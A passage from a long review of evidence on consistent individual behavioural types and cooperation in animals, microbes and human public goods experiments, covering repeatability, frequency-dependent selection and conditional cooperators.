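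McPherson and colleagues did not assign tadpoles to pools at random. The pools with predators held an average of 6.5 tadpoles, compared with 54 in the others, so crowding may have contributed to the result. The dragonfly larvae may also have eaten certain kinds of tadpole first. Four days of tests cannot show whether the differences would last into adulthood.

Repeatability depends on the interval between tests because some influences last for weeks but not for years. Suppose lifelong tendencies contribute 10 units of variance to a behaviour, changes in body condition over a season contribute 30, and daily fluctuations contribute 60. Two tests a day apart measure each animal in the same condition, so repeatability is (10 + 30)/100, or 0.4. Two tests a year apart give 0.1, because only the lifelong tendencies persist.

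Bell and colleagues found that repeatability was clearly higher when less than a year separated the tests, but only after they excluded two very large studies that had masked the effect. In one, courtship in 972 fruit flies had low repeatability over a short interval. In the other, habitat choice in 1,318 kestrels had high repeatability between years. *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes* shows the same pattern within one group of fish, in how far each swam in an unfamiliar arena. Repeatability was 0.80 between tests in January and 0.56 between tests in March, but only 0.48 and 0.36 over the longer intervals.

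In *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues warn against using short-term estimates of repeatability as evidence of lifelong consistency. They call estimates "pseudo-repeatability" when they do not capture the individual differences researchers want to measure. Many models of behavioural types assume that a strategy lasts for life, and only measurements spread over much of an animal's life can test that assumption.

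Long-term studies in the wild have found that social behaviour has rather low repeatability. In *Active crocodiles are less sociable*, Baker, Class and colleagues (2024) implanted transmitters in 118 estuarine crocodiles in an Australian river and tracked them for an average of 3.7 years during a ten-year study. They counted two crocodiles as associating if the same underwater receiver detected both within four minutes of each other. A crocodile's monthly sociability was the share of tagged crocodiles in its part of the river that it associated with. Sociability had a repeatability of 0.13, compared with 0.37 for daily distance travelled.

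*Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants* followed 34 males over several years and reported a repeatability of 0.17 for friendly behaviour and 0.14 for aggression. The social setting explained more of the variation than the elephant's identity did, accounting for 21 per cent in friendly behaviour and 27 per cent in aggression. This is probably common in social behaviour because, unlike swimming across an empty tank, it depends on the other animals present.

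### Helping in cooperative breeders

The most direct evidence about cooperation comes from cooperative breeders, species in which some adults help raise others' young. Houslay and colleagues found repeatabilities of about 0.1 for helping in meerkats, close to those for the crocodiles and elephants. The genetic share of the meerkats' lasting differences is also consistent with the 52 per cent estimated across species.

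Low repeatability in single observations can still produce visible differences over a lifetime, because temporary influences partly cancel out. If a behaviour has a repeatability R in single observations, and the other influences are independent each time, the repeatability of an average over n observations is

nR / (1 + (n − 1)R).

With R = 0.10, the repeatability of an average over ten litters is 0.53. Observing a meerkat with one litter therefore tells us little about whether it is a generous helper, but observing it with ten tells us a fair amount. The lasting differences between individuals are still modest, with a standard deviation about a third of that of single observations (√0.10 ≈ 0.32).

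Whether such differences remain after accounting for age, sex and group size depends partly on how researchers calculate repeatability. Suppose the variance in babysitting is 100 units, of which individual tendencies contribute 10, lasting differences between groups 20, age 30 and everything else 40. If researchers ignore the groups, those 20 units look like individual differences and repeatability appears to be 0.30. Separating the groups reduces it to 0.10. If researchers then remove the variance due to age from the total, repeatability rises to 10/70, or 0.14, although the individuals are no more consistent.

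Nakagawa and colleagues call the last figure an adjusted repeatability. They recommend removing differences caused by measurement, such as those between observers, but usually keeping biological influences such as age in the total. Sex is harder to classify. Female meerkats help more than males throughout life, but this does not explain why two females of the same age differ. A study can report a higher or lower repeatability depending on which of these differences it includes.

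An animal's condition also affects how much it helps. In field experiments on meerkats, Tim Clutton-Brock and colleagues gave some helpers extra food, and these helpers then contributed more to raising pups. Some helpers may therefore be consistently generous because they are consistently well fed. *The behaviour–performance continuum* (Careau, Agnani and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes what an animal can do from what it chooses to do, and notes that many tests measure a mixture of the two. A meerkat that brings pups more food may be more willing to give it away or better at finding it. Correcting for body weight would remove only part of the effect of this difference in ability.

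Jennifer Sanderson and colleagues reported in 2015 that wild banded mongooses differed consistently in how much they guarded pups at the den and escorted them on foraging trips. Researchers need to compare escorting across several litters because an adult often stays with one pup for weeks, feeding and protecting it. Observations within a single litter may therefore measure the strength of that partnership rather than a general tendency to help.

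Western bluebird helpers are mostly sons that stay near their parents. Anne Charmantier, Amber Keyser and Daniel Promislow used long-term records of a wild population to estimate how closely relatives resembled one another in helping. In 2007 they reported heritable variation in the tendencies to help and to receive help, which they described as the first evidence of its kind. Unlike the meerkat studies, theirs concerned whether a bird helped at all, not how much it helped.

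A young bluebird can help only if its parents are alive and nesting nearby. Sons were less likely to stay on territories from which Janis Dickinson and Andrew McGowan had removed much of the mistletoe, whose berries the birds eat in winter. If families keep rich territories for several generations, helping could run in families because of the territories as well as genes. Comparing distant relatives that live apart can make it easier to separate these effects, but it requires many birds with known ancestry.

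Researchers have also measured more conventional personality traits in the Seychelles warbler, a cooperative breeder. *Repeatable and heritable behavioural variation in a wild cooperative breeder* reports a heritability of 0.17 for exploration of an unfamiliar environment, with additive genetic variation accounting for 65 per cent of the lasting differences between birds. For exploration of an unfamiliar object, both figures were close to zero. Two tests that seem to measure the same trait can therefore give very different estimates of its heritability. Neither test shows whether exploratory warblers are better helpers.

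The evidence from cooperative breeders supports small, partly inherited differences in helping, but gives little sign of the sharp division into cooperators and defectors that some models predict. Low repeatability does not by itself rule out such a division, because two types that differ only slightly in their average behaviour, or a few committed helpers among many flexible ones, could also produce it. Researchers would have to check whether the distribution of individual averages has one peak or two.

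### Animals with identical genes

Some researchers have tested whether individuality needs genetic differences by studying genetically identical animals. The Amazon molly is a small freshwater fish whose females produce genetically identical daughters. The females mate with males of related species, whose sperm triggers development but normally contributes no genes.

Max Wolf, who helped develop the models of responsiveness and asset protection, published an experiment with these fish in 2017 with David Bierbach and Kate Laskowski. They isolated some mollies directly after birth in nearly identical tanks and gave others different amounts of social experience. The isolated fish differed consistently in how active they were, although the researchers had expected them to behave alike. Fish that had grown up with companions differed from one another no more than the isolated fish did.

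The theory of social niche specialisation predicts that living together makes individuals more different. An experiment with social spiders appeared to confirm this, but the journal retracted the paper in 2020 because of irregularities in the data. The second result from the mollies does not support the prediction either, although it is a weak test. The fish had no tasks to divide, and the researchers measured swimming, in which one fish gains little by doing the opposite of another.

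The 2017 experiment tested the fish when they were already several weeks old, so it could not show when their differences began. In 2022, Laskowski, Bierbach, Wolf and colleagues addressed this by again separating newborn mollies into identical tanks and recording each fish's position every three seconds during its first ten weeks. The fish already differed clearly in activity on their first day of life. These differences predicted their behaviour at least ten weeks later, and individuality gradually strengthened.

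Since the fish lived alone, no observers, rivals or partners could have kept their behaviour consistent. Something before birth must have started the differences, perhaps the amount of yolk in the egg, chemical marks that affect how genes work, or chance events in the growing brain. The later strengthening of these differences fits a positive feedback, in which an active fish develops in ways that keep it active. But the differences could also strengthen without feedback if young fish behave erratically and settle down as they mature. To test for feedback, researchers would have to change a fish's early activity and see whether the change lasted.

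The mice that Julia Freund and colleagues studied in 2013 shared an environment instead of living apart. The researchers put 40 inbred females into a large enclosure with several levels, tubes and toys, and followed them for three months with implanted radio tags. They measured how evenly each mouse spread its time over the enclosure, using a quantity called roaming entropy. If a mouse spends a fraction pᵢ of its time near antenna i, its entropy is

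−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The measure of roaming is zero for a mouse that never leaves one spot and highest for a mouse that divides its time equally among all the antennas. Differences in roaming between the mice grew over the three months. The mice that came to explore more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in learning and memory.

This correlation does not show whether exploration promoted the growth of neurons or mice with more new neurons explored more. The mice also met one another constantly, so some may have avoided places that others had occupied. Because all 40 lived in one enclosure, the experiment could not separate the effects of social life from those of varied surroundings or differences present at birth. Freund and colleagues showed that individuality can grow among genetically identical animals in one environment, and the molly study showed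 that it can begin without social contact.

Both experiments, like the work on inbred fruit flies, show that behavioural types do not require genetic polymorphism, but not that the types benefit the animals. An active molly may do as well as an inactive one, or it may do worse because its development went slightly wrong. Laskowski and colleagues describe their results as a null model, a baseline for the individuality that appears without genetic or environmental differences.

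An experiment with clonal raider ants is more directly relevant to cooperation. In 2018 Yuko Ulrich and colleagues tracked small colonies of workers that were nearly identical in age and genes. Workers divided labour more in larger groups, with some consistently spending more time away from the nest than others. This division appeared in groups as small as six, and larger groups also raised more young per worker.

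Unlike the mollies, these ants had roles to divide, and group size affected how far they specialised. But in Ulrich and colleagues' model, the benefits of larger groups came mainly from size itself and less from the division of labour. Clonal workers also have no genetic conflict of interest, because each passes on the same genes whichever of them does the work, whereas in the snowdrift game a sitter gains at the shoveller's expense. The ants show that identical individuals can settle into different cooperative roles, but not that they would do so when the roles compete to leave descendants.

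## Tests of selection on behavioural types in animals

Measuring the fitness of two types once cannot show whether selection keeps both in a population. In the snowdrift game, for example, cooperators and defectors have equal fitness at the balance point, but so do two types whose behaviour has no effect on fitness. The two cases differ only when the proportions shift. The type that has become rarer then does better in the snowdrift game, whereas neutral types still have equal fitness.

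A direct test changes how common a type is, keeps the number of animals and their conditions the same, and checks whether each type does better when it is rare. *Frequency-dependent survival in natural guppy populations* (2006) describes such a test in three wild populations. Researchers changed the proportions of male colour patterns, and males with rare patterns survived better than males with common ones. Colour types are much easier to manipulate than behavioural types, because a biologist can see which type a fish belongs to.

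### Rovers and sitters

Fitzpatrick, Feder and colleagues (2007) directly tested selection on a behavioural difference in *Maintaining a behaviour polymorphism by frequency-dependent selection on a single gene*. The fruit fly gene *foraging* has two common variants, "rover" and "sitter". Rover larvae crawl further while feeding than sitters, about 4.6 cm against 3.5 cm in one comparison, and are more likely to move to a new patch of food.

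The researchers put 32 newly hatched larvae in each vial, with rovers and sitters in a ratio of 3:1, 1:1 or 1:3. The food contained either 25 or 15 per cent of the usual yeast and sugar. On the 25 per cent diet, survival to the pupal stage did not depend on the ratio. On the 15 per cent diet, each type had its highest relative survival when the other outnumbered it three to one.

Rovers and sitters might have differed in other genes too, so Fitzpatrick and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sitter-like mutant that differed from rovers only in the *foraging* gene. Each type again survived best when rare. A third version, which counted how many larvae survived to adulthood, gave the same result. Few studies of any trait have traced an advantage of being rare to a single gene.

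The experiment shows that selection can keep both types in a population under fairly narrow conditions. The rarer type had an advantage when food was cut by 85 per cent but not when it was cut by 75 per cent. It always made up at least a quarter of the larvae, so the experiment did not test whether a single rover could invade a population of sitters. The reason for the advantage is unclear. Larvae may compete most with their own type, or each type may make feeding easier for the other.

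Larvae could well run short of food as they use up a rotting fruit, but *'Foraging' for a place to lay eggs* (2017) notes that biologists know little about how rovers and sitters live in nature. It also found that rover females lay a larger share of their eggs on poor food than sitters do, so mothers may influence how often the two types of larvae meet.

The same gene affects behaviour in adults. According to *Aggressive behaviours, food deprivation and the foraging gene* (2017), rovers fight more offensively than sitters and move faster from a first approach to holding and boxing. One gene can thus link foraging and fighting, which a personality study would measure separately. An advantage of rarity might also maintain both fighting styles, but the experiments with larvae did not test this.

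### Cooperators and cheats in yeast

In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden tested the snowdrift game with yeast, Hauert's example of the continuous game. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme, invertase, to break down sucrose. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (2013), a producing cell captures only about 1 per cent of the resulting sugars, and the rest diffuse away to other cells. Gore and colleagues grew producers together with a "cheat" strain that lacked the gene for invertase. Over a wide range of conditions, each strain increased when rare, and the mixture settled at a stable proportion.

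One per cent seems too little to save the producers. It is enough because a starving cell benefits much more from a little extra sugar than a well-fed one. Gore and colleagues found that growth rose roughly with the 0.15th power of the available sugar. If a share f of the cells are producers, a simple version of their model gives

growth of a producer = (0.01 + 0.99f)^0.15 − c

growth of a cheat = (0.99f)^0.15,

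where c is the growth a producer loses by making the enzyme. The captured 1 per cent is worth the following:

| Share of producers | Extra growth from the captured sugar |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 |
| 10% | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.003 |

If the cost c is 0.02, producers gain on balance when they make up 1 per cent of the cells and lose when they make up 10 per cent, so the population settles at about 4 per cent producers. If growth instead rose in direct proportion to sugar, the captured share would always be worth 0.01, less than the cost, and cheats would take over. The shape of the benefit curve determines whether the types coexist, as it does in the continuous snowdrift game.

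The balance can also evolve. If producers kept 5 per cent of the sugar, the same model would settle at about 30 per cent producers. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (2024) reports a change in this direction in a microbial population, where cooperators spread as they kept more of the resource.

The experiment is good evidence for coexistence, but does little to explain why an individual should keep its type. The researchers had deleted the cheats' invertase gene, so these cells could not start producing. The producers were normal yeast, which makes less invertase when glucose is plentiful. It therefore does the opposite of the cells around it, which Gore and colleagues noted is the best response in a snowdrift game. Selection thus maintained one fixed type and one flexible type.

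Non-producers also occur naturally. Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*, reports that about a tenth of yeast strains do not secrete invertase. This difference between strains does not show that producers and cheats live together in one wild population. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a mixture of producers and cheats could grow better as a group than producers alone. In the continuous snowdrift game, by contrast, everyone's payoff fell in the split population.

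### Types that arose from a single clone

Gore and colleagues started with both strains, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues started with both kinds of larvae. Testing how types arise requires a uniform population and many generations. Such tests are easiest with bacteria. In 1998 Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano let genetically uniform populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grow in unshaken tubes of broth. Within days, mutation and selection had produced several forms. One, the wrinkly spreader, makes a sticky substance that holds its cells in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Rare forms could often invade common ones. In shaken tubes, where conditions were the same throughout, the populations stayed nearly uniform.

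Paul and Katrina Rainey showed in 2003 that the mat is a form of cooperation. Making the substance slows a cell's growth, but the mat gives all its members access to oxygen. Mutation soon produces cells that do not make the substance, and these grow faster inside the mat and weaken it until it sinks. Selection can therefore produce cooperators and cheats from a single clone. But the bacteria needed a tube with different conditions at the top and bottom, a difference they helped create by using oxygen. Single mutations could also switch a cell from one form to the other, which makes a split much easier than it would be for a behaviour that depends on many genes, each with a small effect.

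### Lizards and ruffs

Some animals have types as distinct as those of bacteria. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of getting mates. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories. Blue males hold smaller ones and guard their mates, while yellow males resemble females and mate secretly on other males' territories. Orange males take mates from blue ones, yellow males mate undetected on orange males' territories, and blue males keep yellow ones away.

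Sinervo and Calsbeek (2006), in *The Developmental, Physiological, Neural and Genetical Causes and Consequences of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, analysed how many offspring males of each colour sired among different neighbours, and found a pattern close to rock–paper–scissors. In such a game, a rare type does not always have an advantage, since a rare orange male does well among blue males but badly among yellow ones. They contrast this with damselflies, whose females come in three colour types. Male damselflies learn to look for the common types, so any type has an advantage when it is rare.

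Rock–paper–scissors does not guarantee coexistence, because the swings in frequency can grow until one type disappears. Sinervo and Calsbeek suggest that populations with only one or two types may have lost the others this way. The evidence for males comes mainly from observing natural changes in frequency. Female lizards also have inherited throat colours and differ in the size and number of their eggs. Sinervo and colleagues changed the frequencies of the female types on large field plots.

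In 2003 Barry Sinervo and Jean Clobert reported that genetically similar blue male lizards tend to settle next to each other and do better as neighbours, while orange males do not form such partnerships. Cooperativeness is therefore part of an inherited type that includes colour, aggression and mating behaviour, which makes it difficult to say whether selection acts on cooperation or on another trait inherited with it.

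Ruffs are wading birds whose males gather to display to females. Most males are "independents", which defend small display courts. A minority are "satellites", which have paler plumage, defend no court and display beside an independent on his court. Together the two may attract more females, but they also compete to mate with them. Lank, Smith and Hanotte (1995), in *Genetic polymorphism for alternative mating behaviour in lekking male ruff Philomachus pugnax*, established that the difference is genetic. Researchers later found a third type of male, the rare "faeder", which looks like a female, and traced the types to a supergene, a stretch of chromosome with over a hundred genes that is reversed in satellites and faeders.

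Inheriting two reversed copies is fatal, which offers another explanation for coexistence. Suppose 15 per cent of ruffs carry one reversed copy and mating is random. Carriers then need to leave only about 10 per cent more offspring than other birds, averaged over both sexes, to make up for the young that die. If reversed copies became more common, more chicks would inherit two and die, and the copies would become rarer again. Both types can persist even if a satellite's mating success does not depend on how many other satellites there are. Lizards and ruffs both have inherited behavioural types, but only the lizards provide good evidence that the social game maintains them.

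These species show that an interbreeding population can contain fixed, inherited behavioural types for a very long time. A few genes or a supergene hold each type's traits together and prevent intermediates. Ordinary personality varies gradually and has no such mechanism. A bird that is slightly bolder than its neighbour may differ from it in hundreds of genes as well as in its upbringing. The morphs therefore fit the models of evolutionary branching in which a few genes come to control the trait, but they do not show that the same process maintains smooth variation in boldness or helping.

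### Great tits and the beech crop

Field studies of gradual variation usually measure each animal's behaviour, release it, and record how long it lives or how many offspring it has. In 2004 Niels Dingemanse, Christiaan Both, Piet Drent and Joost Tinbergen published such a study of great tits in the Netherlands. They scored how quickly each bird explored an unfamiliar room and tracked their survival for three years.

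In the two years with few beech seeds, an important winter food, fast-exploring females and slow-exploring males survived better. In the year with a large crop, the pattern reversed in both sexes. The number of offspring that survived to breed also depended on the parents' exploration scores, and this relationship changed from year to year. Dingemanse and colleagues suggested that the seed crop alters how strongly birds compete for food and territories.

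The study showed that no single type was always best, but it included only one year with a large crop, so anything else unusual about that year could have caused the reversal. The study also could not test whether each type recovered when rare.

A much larger study by Alexia Mouchet, Dingemanse and colleagues in 2021 combined data on more than 3,500 great tits from five populations in western Europe, each followed for 4 to 18 years. Selection on exploration differed mainly from place to place and less from year to year. Across all places and years, exploration had no average effect on fitness. Selection that varies between places could maintain behavioural types if birds move between those places.

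### Do bold animals die young?

Many theories of personality assume a trade-off in which bold animals gain more food or matings but die sooner. Maria Moiron, Kate Laskowski and Petri Niemelä tested the survival part of this assumption in a 2020 meta-analysis. Behaviour explained about 6 per cent of the variation in survival, but risk-taking animals did not die sooner overall. In the wild, they lived longer than cautious ones.

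In 2022 Elène Haave-Audet and colleagues combined almost 200 studies of behaviour, survival and reproduction. Behaviour had no consistent overall effect on fitness. In studies that measured both survival and reproduction, behaviour associated with better survival also tended to be associated with more reproduction, which is the opposite of a trade-off. A likely explanation is that some animals obtain more food, which lets them be bold and still live long and breed well.

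These results are evidence against a general rule that boldness shortens life in exchange for more offspring. Particular species may still show this trade-off, because strong effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Differences in how much food animals have could also hide a trade-off that each animal faces. Researchers would have to compare animals with equal resources, or change the behaviour itself, to reveal it.

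In *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies*, Herdegen-Radwan and Raubic (2026) did find a trade-off of this kind in captivity. They timed how quickly 399 guppies of known ancestry left a dark refuge, at four ages between 4 and 16 months. A third of the fish were missing from the last test, and those that had left the refuge quickly when young were less likely to survive until then. The genetic correlation between caution and survival was 0.40, although the data were compatible with values from 0.05 to 0.69. The tanks had no predators, so bold fish may have died sooner because they aged faster or used more energy. In earlier work on the same population, bold males sired more offspring.

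It is less clear whether these fish had lasting personalities. Long-term repeatability was only 0.03 in females and 0.06 in males. Yet heritability in males was between 0.19 and 0.34 at every age, and the same genes were apparently involved throughout. Those genes alone should produce a long-term repeatability of about 0.2 or more. The model that produced the low estimates fitted lifelong and age-specific differences together, so some lasting variation may have been counted as age-specific.

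### Different reefs and different predators

Two recent field studies looked for local conditions that favour different types. *Personality variation in a marine snail and heterogeneous selection in natural populations* tested 1,312 wavy turban snails from the coast of southern California and nearby Santa Catalina Island. The researchers measured how far each snail crawled in an unfamiliar dish and how soon it emerged after they prodded it into its shell. They released the snails on four reefs and searched for them monthly. They used growth and survival over about half a year to estimate how much body mass snails of each type produced, which closely predicts how many eggs or sperm a snail can make.

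Selection differed even between nearby reefs. At White Point, snails that explored somewhat less than average did best. At Bailey's Reef, the most and the least exploratory snails both did better than those in between. Since snail larvae drift between neighbouring reefs, these differences in selection could help maintain variation in the region.

Other results fitted the theory less well. Reefs with similar predators did not have similar patterns of selection. Island snails differed more from one another in exploration than mainland snails did, although selection on the island more strongly favoured intermediate behaviour, which should have reduced this variation. Two reefs per region, studied for half a year, may be too small a sample of the selection that shaped these populations.

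McKee, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Predator hunting modes induce varied selection pressures on prey personality*, asked whether different predators kill different behavioural types. They tested 98 wild cotton rats in the Florida Everglades for boldness and activity, fitted them with radio collars and released them where they were caught. Predators killed 50, and half of the rats died within about 77 days. Neither trait predicted a rat's overall risk.

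The results changed when McKee and colleagues separated the predators. Birds and mammals, which search for prey, killed 33 rats and were more likely to kill shy and active ones. A rat that took 100 seconds longer to emerge from a tunnel had about an 18 per cent higher risk of being killed. Snakes, which mostly wait in ambush, killed 11 and seemed to kill the less active rats, but the evidence for this was weak. They had expected the opposite, that searching predators would find inactive prey and ambushers would catch active prey. They estimated that a reliable analysis of the snakes might need about 300 rats.

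Even if both patterns are real, opposite preferences do not by themselves keep both types in a population. Suppose birds and mammals kill 30 per cent of active rats and 20 per cent of inactive ones, while snakes kill 5 and 15 per cent. Each type loses 35 per cent in total, whatever its frequency. If snakes became slightly more common, inactive rats would keep declining. Predators would maintain both types if they concentrated on whichever was more common, as male damselflies do when looking for females. McKee and colleagues did not vary the proportions of the types, so their study could not show whether predators do this.

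### Does living together create lasting roles?

Other studies test whether living with the same companions makes individuals more consistent and more different from one another, as social niche specialisation predicts.

Three papers on social spiders once provided the most direct support, and journals retracted all of them in 2020. In 2014, Kate Laskowski and Jonathan Pruitt reported in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* that spiders kept with the same companions developed stronger personalities than spiders whose groups the researchers kept changing. Andreas Modlmeier, Laskowski, Pruitt and colleagues reported a similar effect in *Biology Letters* that year. In 2016, Laskowski, Pierre-Olivier Montiglio and Pruitt reported in *The American Naturalist* that breaking up established groups harmed both individuals and groups.

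Pruitt had supplied the data for these papers. When Laskowski re-examined the data, she found many duplicated values among measurements that should have been independent, and no longer trusted the results. Journals have since retracted other papers by Pruitt. None of the three papers can count as evidence for social niche specialisation, though their retraction does not show that the idea is wrong.

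Work on fish gives the idea limited support. In 2014 Laskowski and Alison Bell studied groups of sticklebacks and found that the fish's existing personalities explained their social differences better than roles formed in the group did. In 2007 Ralph Bergmüller and Michael Taborsky had tested helpers of a cooperative cichlid, *Neolamprologus pulcher*, and found that those that explored more also did more to defend the territory. Helpers that defended more did less to maintain it when the breeders were present. This looks like a division of roles, but the study did not vary how long the fish lived together, and exploratory fish may simply be better suited to defence.

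*Individuals that are consistent in risk-taking benefit during collective foraging* tested a different part of the argument: whether consistency benefits the individual. The researchers timed how soon each of 36 sticklebacks left a refuge, twice alone, twice in pairs and twice in groups of four. Fish whose two solitary times were similar were more likely to lead their partner out, whether or not they were bold, and they ate a larger share of the food. In groups of four, consistency had no clear effect on how much a fish ate. The measure of consistency was crude because it compared only two trials. The experiment supports the idea that consistency can benefit a fish when it is with others, but does not show that being with others makes fish more consistent.

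If social life creates stable roles, social species might also have stronger personalities than solitary ones. Tchabovsky, Surkova and Savinetskaya (2024), in *Multi-assay approach shows species-associated personality patterns in two socially distinct gerbil species*, compared 12 midday gerbils, which are solitary, with 9 Mongolian gerbils, which live in family groups. They measured boldness in three situations. All six correlations between situations were clear in the solitary species, compared with three in the social one. Boldness and social shyness were more repeatable over time in the solitary species, but exploration and anxiety were much more repeatable in the social one.

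Tchabovsky and colleagues conclude that social life may favour flexibility, contrary to the theory. The conclusion is tentative because they tested so few animals. Sophie von Merten and colleagues had also reported the opposite in shrews in 2017, finding stronger differences in the more social species. The gerbils had lived alone for two months before the tests, so they had no current social roles to maintain. Tests on isolated animals may miss differences in such roles. For example, Higashi (2026), in *Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging*, studied people searching for rewards in groups and found stable differences in whom they followed that their behaviour when alone did not predict.

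The most relevant test for cooperation concerns wild meerkats. Alecia Carter, Sinead English and Tim Clutton-Brock reasoned in 2014 that if females specialise early in different roles, future breeders should help less when young and save their strength for competition. They found no such difference. How much a female helped before she became dominant also did not predict how much she helped afterwards. Females seem to change their behaviour when their role changes, rather than keeping a behavioural type suited to one role.

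Krüger, Anaya-Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Individualised niches*, still think personality differences could evolve through social niches. This remains plausible, and the clonal ants that divided labour more in larger groups are consistent with it. But there is little evidence that contact with the same companions causes animals to take fixed roles.

### Which parts of the explanation have evidence

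The studies differ in what they can reveal about how types arise, why they coexist and why individuals keep them:

| Study | Origin | Coexistence | Consistency | Cooperation measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers and sitters (Fitzpatrick and colleagues) | No | Direct test | No | No |
| Yeast (Gore and colleagues) | No | Direct test | No | Yes |
| *Pseudomonas* bacteria | Direct test | Direct test | No | Yes |
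| Side-blotched lizards (Sinervo and Calsbeek) | No | Good evidence | No | In blue males |
| Ruffs (Lank and colleagues) | No | Indirect evidence | Genetic mechanism only | Not separately |
| Great tits, snails and cotton rats | No | Varying selection, but no test of rarity | No | No |
| Captive guppies (Herdegen-Radwan and Raubic) | No | Trade-off, but no test of rarity | Measured, not explained | No |
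| Sticklebacks in pairs | No | No | Test of its benefit | No |
| Female meerkats | No | No | Test of early roles | Yes |

Cooperation appears in few rows of the table, and only the experiments with microbes tested whether cooperators do better when rare. One reason is that researchers must identify the helpful animals in a group before they can change the proportion of them. Helping in meerkats has such low repeatability that identifying helpers would take about ten observations of each animal and years of fieldwork.

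This kind of test would be easier with guppies. In the population where predator inspection was most repeatable, averaging two trials per fish would give a score with a repeatability of about 0.6. Researchers could stock some pools mainly with fish that inspect closely and others mainly with fish that hang back, then count each type's surviving offspring. If negative frequency dependence maintains the difference, close inspectors should leave relatively more offspring in the pools where they are rare.

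## Experiments on cooperative types in humans

Economists use experiments to sort people by how they respond to the cooperation of others. They ask each participant what he or she would do in many situations and pay according to the answers. In an hour, economists can learn more about a person this way than a biologist may learn about a meerkat's helpfulness by watching it with ten litters.

### Stating contributions in advance

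In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students in Zurich play a public goods game once, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put in a pot, and each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member.

The students first chose a single contribution. They then filled in a table with 21 rows, stating what they would contribute if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. Economists call this the strategy method. A die then selected one member of each group to contribute according to the table, while the other three gave the single amount they had chosen. If those amounts were 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the selected student gave the amount in his or her row for 6. Any row could therefore affect real earnings. Because there was only one game, nobody could gain by building a reputation.

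Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four of these matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and only 12 per cent of the entries in their tables exceeded the others' average. Thirteen students were free riders, who wrote zero in every row. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others' average rose further, and three fitted none of these patterns. The students' single contributions largely agreed with their tables, averaging 8.4 tokens among conditional cooperators and 2.0 among free riders.

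These types could explain why contributions decline in almost all repeated public goods experiments. Suppose three members of a group each give 80 per cent of what the others averaged in the previous round, and the fourth never gives anything. If the three start by contributing 10 tokens each, their contributions fall to about 5, then 3, then 1.5, even though most of the group is willing to cooperate.

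Conditional cooperation has proved easy to replicate. In 2018 Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 studies that used the method and found an average of 62 per cent conditional cooperators, with similar shares across group sizes and returns. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023) reports 63 per cent conditional cooperators and 15 per cent free riders among 93 students in Munich. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports 76 per cent conditional cooperators and 10 per cent free riders among 845 participants in Lausanne. The original figure of 30 per cent free riders looks high by comparison, though it came from a small sample.

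### Sorting people by what they do

Houser and Kurzban (2003), in *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics*, classified people by their decisions over many rounds. The study, published in 2005, is the best-known attempt to connect types observed in the laboratory with evolutionary theory.

Their 84 participants, mostly students in Arizona, played in groups of four. Each player had 50 tokens per game. A token was worth one cent to the player if kept, or half a cent to every member of the group if put into the pot. All four players first chose a contribution at the same time. They then took turns seeing how much the others were contributing and deciding whether to change their own amount. Once everyone had had a turn, the game had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each turn, and only the contributions at that moment counted. Each participant played seven to ten games, with a new group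 each time.

Houser and Kurzban fitted a straight line relating each player's contributions to the average the others were giving at the time. They classed a player as a free rider if the line stayed below 25 tokens, a cooperator if it stayed at or above 25, and a conditional cooperator, or reciprocator, if it rose from below 25 to above it. For example, someone who gave about 5 tokens when the others gave nothing and 45 when they gave everything would be a reciprocator.

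The results for the first seven games were as follows. The contributions of the other group members follow from the payoff rule and each type's average contribution and earnings:

| Type | Share of players | Own final contribution | Combined final contribution of the other three | Earnings per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders | 20% | 7 tokens | 60 tokens | 76 cents |
| Reciprocators | 63% | 24 tokens | 68 tokens | 72 cents |
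| Cooperators | 13% | 37 tokens | 78 tokens | 70 cents |

The remaining three players gave less when others gave more.

Houser and Kurzban used the games after the seventh to check whether the types lasted. They could follow 55 of the classified players. The 35 reciprocators among them behaved just as before. Free riders still gave less than their groups and cooperators still gave more, but both moved towards reciprocity. Among free riders, each extra token the others gave was at first associated with about 0.2 extra tokens of their own, and later with more than 0.8. Some of the shift may be a statistical effect, because people who look extreme in one set of noisy decisions tend to look less extreme in the next. The sessions lasted about 90 minutes, so the experiment could not show whether the types are consistent over months.

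The mix of types in a group also predicted the size of its final pot. Houser and Kurzban gave each group no points for each free rider, one for each reciprocator and two for each cooperator. The pot could hold at most 200 tokens, and each extra point was associated with about 21 more tokens, or 25 in the later games. A classification that reflected only random play would not have predicted the size of the pot.

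### What equal earnings can show

The Economist's *Games people play* (2005) reported that the three types had the same average payoffs and suggested that human approaches to cooperation might therefore be evolutionarily stable. The payoffs in the 2003 figures were close but not identical, with free riders earning about 9 per cent more than cooperators.

These similar earnings are surprising, because a player always gains half a cent by withholding a token if nobody else reacts. By contributing less, free riders should have earned about 15 cents more per game than cooperators. The actual gap was 6 cents, because the others in a cooperator's group gave more. Reciprocators raised their contributions when they saw a cooperator's tokens in the pot and reduced them when a free rider held back. Their reactions made up for more than half of what cooperators lost by giving.

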